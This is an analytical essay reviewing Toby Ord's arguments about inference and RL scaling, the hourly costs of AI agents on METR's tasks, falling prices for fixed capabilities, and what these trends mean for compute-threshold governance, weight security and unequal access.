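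According to Mowshowitz, Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they might look better on this text than on others. Ivanov tests this possibility in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in response to a post by Ord. He measured 19 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the type of text made little difference to his results. This makes it less likely that using code in general is a problem, but it doesn't rule out something peculiar to OpenAI's test set.

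Ivanov's main result is relevant to Ord's wider thesis. He measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores rose by 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall, but by only 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models. Roughly half the progress (with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came from something other than better base models. That half includes gains from both RL training and longer answers. So even among reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, better pre-training may account for about as much progress as everything that came after it.

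### The forecast and the record of 2026

In February 2026 a forum reader asked Ord whether steady progress through the end of the year would show that developers had found a new source of growth. Ord said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought RL training could grow roughly another tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could pay for a training run of that size.

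The slowdown he expected for 2026 has not appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. According to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of the existing trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report fast progress on METR's tests and say that progress is getting harder to measure.

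Ord argues that costs will explode, and he warned that a benchmark that ignores cost might hardly show the problem. His warning applies to the index, which doesn't hold spending fixed, so rising scores can't refute his claim about compute. They do count against his expectation that progress itself would slow a little.

He also cautioned that RL training helps most with tasks that have checkable answers and that companies care about, so benchmarks may make recent models look more capable than they are. A separate analysis by Epoch AI provides some support for this. Epoch looked for acceleration on four measures and found none on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent RL training has not focused on that kind of test.

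METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most direct challenge to the forecast. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation properly.

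The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale RL training a year later than OpenAI did. This rival explanation suits Ord's argument better, because each company would then have had one speed-up from RL training, and nothing yet suggests a second. But OpenAI's faster pace has lasted about two years, which is a long time for a one-off boost that was supposed to fade.

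If METR's explanation is correct, Ord could be right about compute but wrong in his forecast. He treats compute scaling as one of several influences on AI progress, and explicitly leaves open whether AI will speed up its own development. A smaller contribution from compute would lengthen timelines only if nothing else made up the difference.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the update adds little independent support to METR's finding.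 Their forecast conflicts directly with Ord's expectation that progress will slow appreciably in 2027.

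## What use costs, and what follows for governance

If a model's best results depend on very long answers, AI could become more capable and less affordable at the same time. In December 2025 Ord looked for signs of this in METR's tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps.

### From time horizons to hourly costs

METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, each with a measured or estimated human completion time. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from its length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses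 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a horizon of two hours, while GPT-2 could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds.

A model's horizon does not include the cost of reaching it. When Ord asked METR what its tests had cost, METR explained that it keeps spending on each model until the results stop improving, and sometimes goes far past that point. He turned instead to a chart in METR's report on GPT-5, which shows the horizons several models reach at different budgets per task. He divides the budget by the horizon to get what he calls the hourly cost. A model that needs $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $120 an hour, the same as the human software engineer on the chart.

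| | Hourly cost at a cheaper point | Hourly cost near its longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

On these figures, GPT-5's cost per task rises from about $10 for 45-minute tasks to $240 for two-hour tasks, which is about 25 times as much for tasks less than three times as long. The engineer's bill would rise from $90 to $240.

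Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even when Ord compared each model at its cheapest point. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord was unsure about some of the prices, though. OpenAI's models looked strangely expensive compared with those from Anthropic and xAI, and METR's page suggested that their prices were estimates based on o1, an older and expensive model. The true costs could be several times lower, so Ord warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. This uncertainty also weakens the evidence for the trend, which depends largely on o3 and GPT-5.

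### Does cost rise faster than the length of the task?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a rising bill is not in itself a sign of inference scaling, since a person also charges twice as much for a task that takes twice as long. He would look at the cost ratio, which is the cost of using a model for a task divided by the cost of hiring a person. If a new model does four-hour tasks at 5 per cent of the human cost, and its predecessor did one-hour tasks at 5 per cent, the bill has quadrupled but AI labour is as competitive as before. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that he is right.

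Ord's hourly cost accounts for the length of the task, and dividing it by $120 gives a cost ratio. GPT-5's ratio would rise from 11 per cent for 45-minute tasks to 100 per cent for two-hour tasks. Ord and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about whether the ratio is rising.

A later reply to Ord calculates the ratio of AI cost to human cost from METR's records of individual attempts. It uses the tasks that each model completed and whose length was close to the model's horizon, and estimates the AI cost from the number of tokens. For recent leading models the ratio is about 3 per cent, with no upward trend. Progress is also hardly slower if only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human cost are counted, with horizons still doubling about every three months.

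The reply also explains how Ord could get such different numbers from the same organisation's tests. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, yet under Ord's method the model needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. METR fits its S-curve to tasks of every length, so a success on a four-hour or eight-hour task raises the whole curve and lengthens the horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. To reach its full horizon, a model therefore needs a budget large enough for those long tasks. Ord divides that budget by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks.

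Suppose a model completes four-hour tasks for $16, or $4 an hour, and has a horizon of 1.6 hours. If it needs the $16 budget to reach that horizon, Ord's method divides $16 by 1.6 hours and gives $10 an hour. In METR's data the discrepancy is far larger, between 9 and 64 times the median cost of successful attempts. This is a serious problem for Ord's conclusion, because an error that varies so much between models could create a trend or hide one.

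The 3 per cent figure is biased in the other direction, because models probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and a customer also pays for failed attempts and perhaps for someone to check the results. Including failures raises the ratio noticeably for o1 and o3, but the ratio still shows no upward trend. The token prices are also approximate. Even if the true ratio were 10 per cent, the evidence would favour Greenblatt on METR's tasks.

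Even then, agents might not be cheap for every kind of work. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed measuring the budget at which people become better value than an agent, and tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1 per cent improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' break-even budgets were between zero and $3,000. METR thinks much of the money went on inefficient experiments, but doubts that a better set-up would have raised the maximum improvement. When people have already worked heavily on a problem, agents can find the easy gains cheaply and then stop being worth the money.

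### The price at release and the price a year later

Ord and his critics have so far compared models that were the best available at release. Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

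Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly recreate the web interface of a complex economic model, at an initial cost of $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job will cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

The decline in price might slow. Part of it comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may exaggerate the fall for real work.

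*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds both trends in data from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score on its science and mathematics benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The SWE-bench data are too sparse to establish that the price fell there. Ord can therefore be right that record results are getting more expensive, and Epoch AI can be right that the same results later get cheaper.

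If a new ability first costs *k* times as much as a person, and its price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it matches the human price after log *k* / log *r* years. Even Ord's highest figure, $350 an hour for o3, would fall to $120 within six to eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rose at a constant cost. Among the best-value models, controlling for cost removed about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but less than a fifth on the mock AIME and SWE-bench. By contrast, Ord's October essay found that inference scaling accounted for the smallest share of the gains on GPQA Diamond and the largest on the mock AIME. Both results can be right because Ord controls for tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues control for dollars. As tokens get cheaper, the same budget pays for longer answers, so a model can rely heavily on inference scaling without costing more.

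### What the work cost in 2026

By late 2026, some expert work had become extremely cheap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for $116, or $2.33 per calculation. An expert paid $120 an hour would cost $960 for a full eight-hour day, so Astra's cost could be as low as 0.2 per cent of the expert's. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved only 27 and wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra, so longer answers can't explain Astra's higher score. DeepSeek's model still cost less to run because its price per token was much lower.

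Open-ended work costs more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics research projects, the median run with Astra at its highest setting cost $15, and one run in twenty cost more than $90. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each model up to $300 for each of 68 mathematical conjectures. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two, and the 66 failed attempts used up their budgets, nearly $20,000 in total.

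The companies themselves are spending heavily on agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers spend up to $23,000.

These sums don't include the value of the work, so they are not cost ratios. But at a ratio of 3 per cent, $2,400 a day for each researcher would replace $80,000 of human labour a day, or about 670 hours at $120 an hour. That seems far too much. Either the ratio is higher for this kind of research, or the agents are doing a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

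### Effects on governance that fade as prices fall

In his February 2025 paper on governance, Ord considers what would happen if developers stopped scaling up pre-training and put most of their additional compute into running models for users. He argues that the first AI systems to match human workers would then have less immediate impact. A developer can normally use its training chips to run perhaps millions of copies of a finished model. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give safety researchers and governments time to study them before they changed the economy.

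That period could be short, because prices are falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a system that first cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same as that person after 12 to 17 months. That would still be valuable time for safety research, but governments would have to use it quickly. There may be no such period for METR's tasks, where AI already costs a few per cent of what a person does.

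Expensive inference would also make a model's weights less important, because someone who stole them or downloaded them legally would save the cost of training but still have to pay for every answer. In the October version, Ord says only that this would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the benefits and risks of open-weight models. He adds that the danger from people who need only a few good answers, for instance about biological weapons, could increase because more models could produce those answers if given enough inference.

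Falling prices strengthen that exception and weaken the main argument, because the benefits and risks of open weights both grow when most people can afford to run them. As of November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost on GPQA Diamond, while closed models mostly led at the top.

### Training thresholds and unequal access

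Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. As of October 2025, the EU AI Act's threshold was 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). California's newly passed AI safety law, SB 53, used 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue threshold. A similar rule in an executive order by President Biden was no longer in force.

In February, Ord suggested as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be well below both legal thresholds, but it would be as capable as a model above them. Matching a model at the EU threshold would take only about 27 times the usual inference.

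As inference gets cheaper, more people can afford to use it to boost the abilities of a model that falls below the law's training threshold, which makes the threshold less effective. Including inference in the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model counted as dangerous would then depend on how someone used it. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that have had the post-training needed to benefit from long answers, though he admits that this would make the rules more complicated.

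Ord's position softened over the year. In his February paper he wrote that scaling inference would "derail" governance by compute thresholds, but in October he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" such measures. In the later version he left out the rule of thumb and said that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because extra inference eventually stops helping and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that models with more training score higher at any amount of inference, which supports this view.

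Regulators could also test what models can do when given large inference budgets. Ord notes that the EU's AI Office can already designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, while SB 53 has no such option. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to take inference compute into account.

Unequal access is likely to last too. Ord observed that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference, which ended a period when nearly everyone got AI of similar quality. Falling prices eventually make each ability affordable for ordinary users, but by then the best results will require a larger budget. If the cost of running the best model keeps rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, wealthy users will keep their lead, even though everyone's AI improves.

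### Inference used to build the next model

Most of these effects could reverse if a company uses the extra inference for training. The company could have a model think for a long time about many problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model to give answers of that quality immediately. It would pay for the long thinking once, and users would get a stronger model at a low price. Stealing the weights would be worthwhile again, and the company could run many copies as soon as training finished.

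The company could then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to explore thousands of positions, and the network was then trained to predict what the search had found. Within 72 hours, it could win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without any search.

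Ord thinks that a similar process for language models could greatly shorten the time to very capable general AI. However, most of what people want from a language model lacks the clear rules and definite winner of a Go game. The February paper raised the possibility of "explosive growth" in capabilities. The October version refers instead to "more rapid growth" and adds that the lack of any successful use of the method on language models so far is a reason for caution. A milder form of the idea is already common, since the distillation that Epoch AI describes also uses a large model's expensive answers to train a cheaper one.

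Outsiders might not notice this kind of progress. Inference used in training counts towards the EU AI Act's threshold, but the Act requires oversight only once the company places the model on the EU market. Until then, a company could use a much stronger model than the public knew about to build the next one. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term. In October he added that this problem may be a reason to regulate AI companies as a whole instead of individual models.
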